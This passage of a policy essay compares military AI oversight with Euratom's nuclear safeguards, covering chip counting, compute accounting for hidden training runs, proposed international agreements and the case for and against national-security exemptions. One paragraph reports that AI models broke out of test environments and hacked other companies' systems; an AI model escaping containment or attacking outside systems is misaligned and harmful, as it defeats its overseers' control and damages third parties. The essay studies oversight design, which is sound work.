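| Can inspectors measure the stock? | Yes, with some error | They can check known copies only | Yes, by counting |
| Can the holder copy it? | No | Yes, often within minutes | No |
| What does military use do to the civil stock? | Reduces it | Leaves it unchanged | Takes up chips for a time |
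| Does the danger change with age? | Very slowly | Better models may overtake it | Newer chips overtake it within years |

Counting chips is still difficult in practice. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about the chips it had shipped to a company called Megaspeed. Huang had said earlier in the year that he had "counted every one". Hashim and colleagues report that Huang denied knowing of any diversion to China through Megaspeed, and that Warren accused him of lying to Congress. Euratom's own inspectors can count stocks of nuclear material, so it does not depend on a seller's word.

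Even an accurate count of chips would show only where they are, whereas Euratom also checks what holders use their material for. A data centre can process data for a hospital in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon, like a plant that alternates between civil and defence material. Inspectors would therefore have to account for how the chips' computing time is used.

Consider a data centre with 10,000 chips. In a year it has 10,000 × 8,760 = 87.6 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice:

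Calculations per chip-hour: 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸

| Hidden work | Calculations | Chip-hours | Share of the centre's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | 10²⁶ | 69 million | 79 per cent |
| Fine-tuning a model for the ministry | 10²⁴ | 0.69 million | 0.8 per cent |

Chip accounts might reveal that a government was secretly training a frontier model, since an inspector with good records could hardly miss the training. But they would probably not reveal that it had adapted a civil model, because the chip time used could disappear among repairs, failed jobs and idle time.

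A military exemption would weaken even the first check. If the ministry rented part of the centre and could keep its hours secret, the inspector could not tell whether 69 million missing hours were lawful defence work or a hidden project. Defence plutonium causes the same problem in a shared plant. The ministry could reduce the problem by disclosing its total hours but not what it computed, although rivals might still infer something about the size of its programme from the total.

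The comparison also becomes less accurate over time, because AI has no stable equivalent of the IAEA's planning figure for a bomb. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model one year may miss some the next. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would be poorly suited to this problem, because it would let officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it.

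### International bodies and military programmes

No international body controls AI chips or models the way Euratom controls civil nuclear material. Proposals for such a body differ greatly in how much freedom they would leave to armed forces.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a group of countries in banning training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, restricting dangerous research and tracking AI chips to verify compliance.

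The training limit depends on the amount of computing, not its purpose. A defence ministry could use models below the limit but could not train a larger one by classifying the work as military. This is close to the Acheson–Lilienthal approach and faces the same political obstacle. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought suggested that a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match humans at most tasks, could learn from Intelsat. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite communications system together, and its members shared ownership.

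Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, exempted separate satellites that members used solely for national security. An AI project with the same exemption would leave its members free to run their own military programmes. It would be easier to join than a treaty with universal limits, and the United States would be more likely to lead it, but it could not assure other members that nobody was building something more dangerous outside the project.

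That weakness would be more serious for AI than it was for satellites. A member could copy the joint project's weights into its military programme unless the project kept them under its own control. The other members would then have helped pay for the military model. West Germany had a similar fear in 1956, that Euratom would make it help pay for the French bomb.

A third initiative, *Pacing the Frontier*, has so far left open what would happen to military laboratories. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The statement does not propose an agency or a treaty. If military laboratories could automate AI research without limit, a slowdown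 among companies might shift the fastest work to them.

### Whether governments need a full exclusion

Governments have good reasons to protect military AI from outside inspection. The images an army used to fine-tune a model would show what the army watches, and an enemy could use a list of the model's weaknesses to deceive it. This concern is stronger for AI than for uranium, because an inspector can weigh a drum of uranium without learning how a warhead works, but testing a model properly means learning what it can and cannot do.

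Supporters can also cite deterrence, since a country that delays a defensive system until a civil regulator approves it may fall behind a rival with no such rule. General Billotte made a similar case for the French bomb in 1956. The legal argument, in Recital 24, is that the law of armed conflict already applies to the use of force and suits it better than product safety rules.

State consent is the most persuasive reason for national-security exemptions, at least for treaties. Governments that can stay out will not accept controls they believe endanger their defence, as the Euratom talks showed. A strict AI treaty without the United States or China would leave out much of the world's most advanced AI work. The argument is weaker for the AI Act, because the member states were already in the EU and no vote showed whether they would have accepted a derogation.

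Critics worry first about how broadly "national security" can be interpreted. Statewatch's *Cop out*, which mainly criticises police and migration authorities, argues that AI may give biased policing "a veneer of technical objectivity and fairness". A broad security exemption gives these authorities a reason to describe ordinary law enforcement as national security.

A model may also be dangerous regardless of what its user intends. In support of the SAFE AI Act, Jacobs pointed out that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A model in a military laboratory could do the same, and the laboratory's exemption would not make the victims any safer. Residents around the Bay of Gibraltar were in a similar position when HMS Tireless arrived with a damaged reactor.

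The need for secrecy justifies limiting who may inspect military AI, but it does not justify exempting it from all outside checks. Evaluators with security clearance could test whether a model obeys its operators without seeing the army's targets or publishing the results. A ministry could warn the civil regulator of a fault in a shared model without explaining how the fault was found.

Deterrence can also be an argument against complete secrecy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Such a threat works best if each side knows roughly what the other is building, so complete secrecy could make a mistaken attack more likely.

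A derogation therefore seems better suited to most military AI than the AI Act's full exclusion. It could protect classified information while keeping duties to test models for loss of control and to report faults that military and civil versions share. This would be easier to arrange in the United States, where the Commerce Department and the Pentagon answer to the same president, than in Europe, where a defence ministry would have to trust officials from outside its government.
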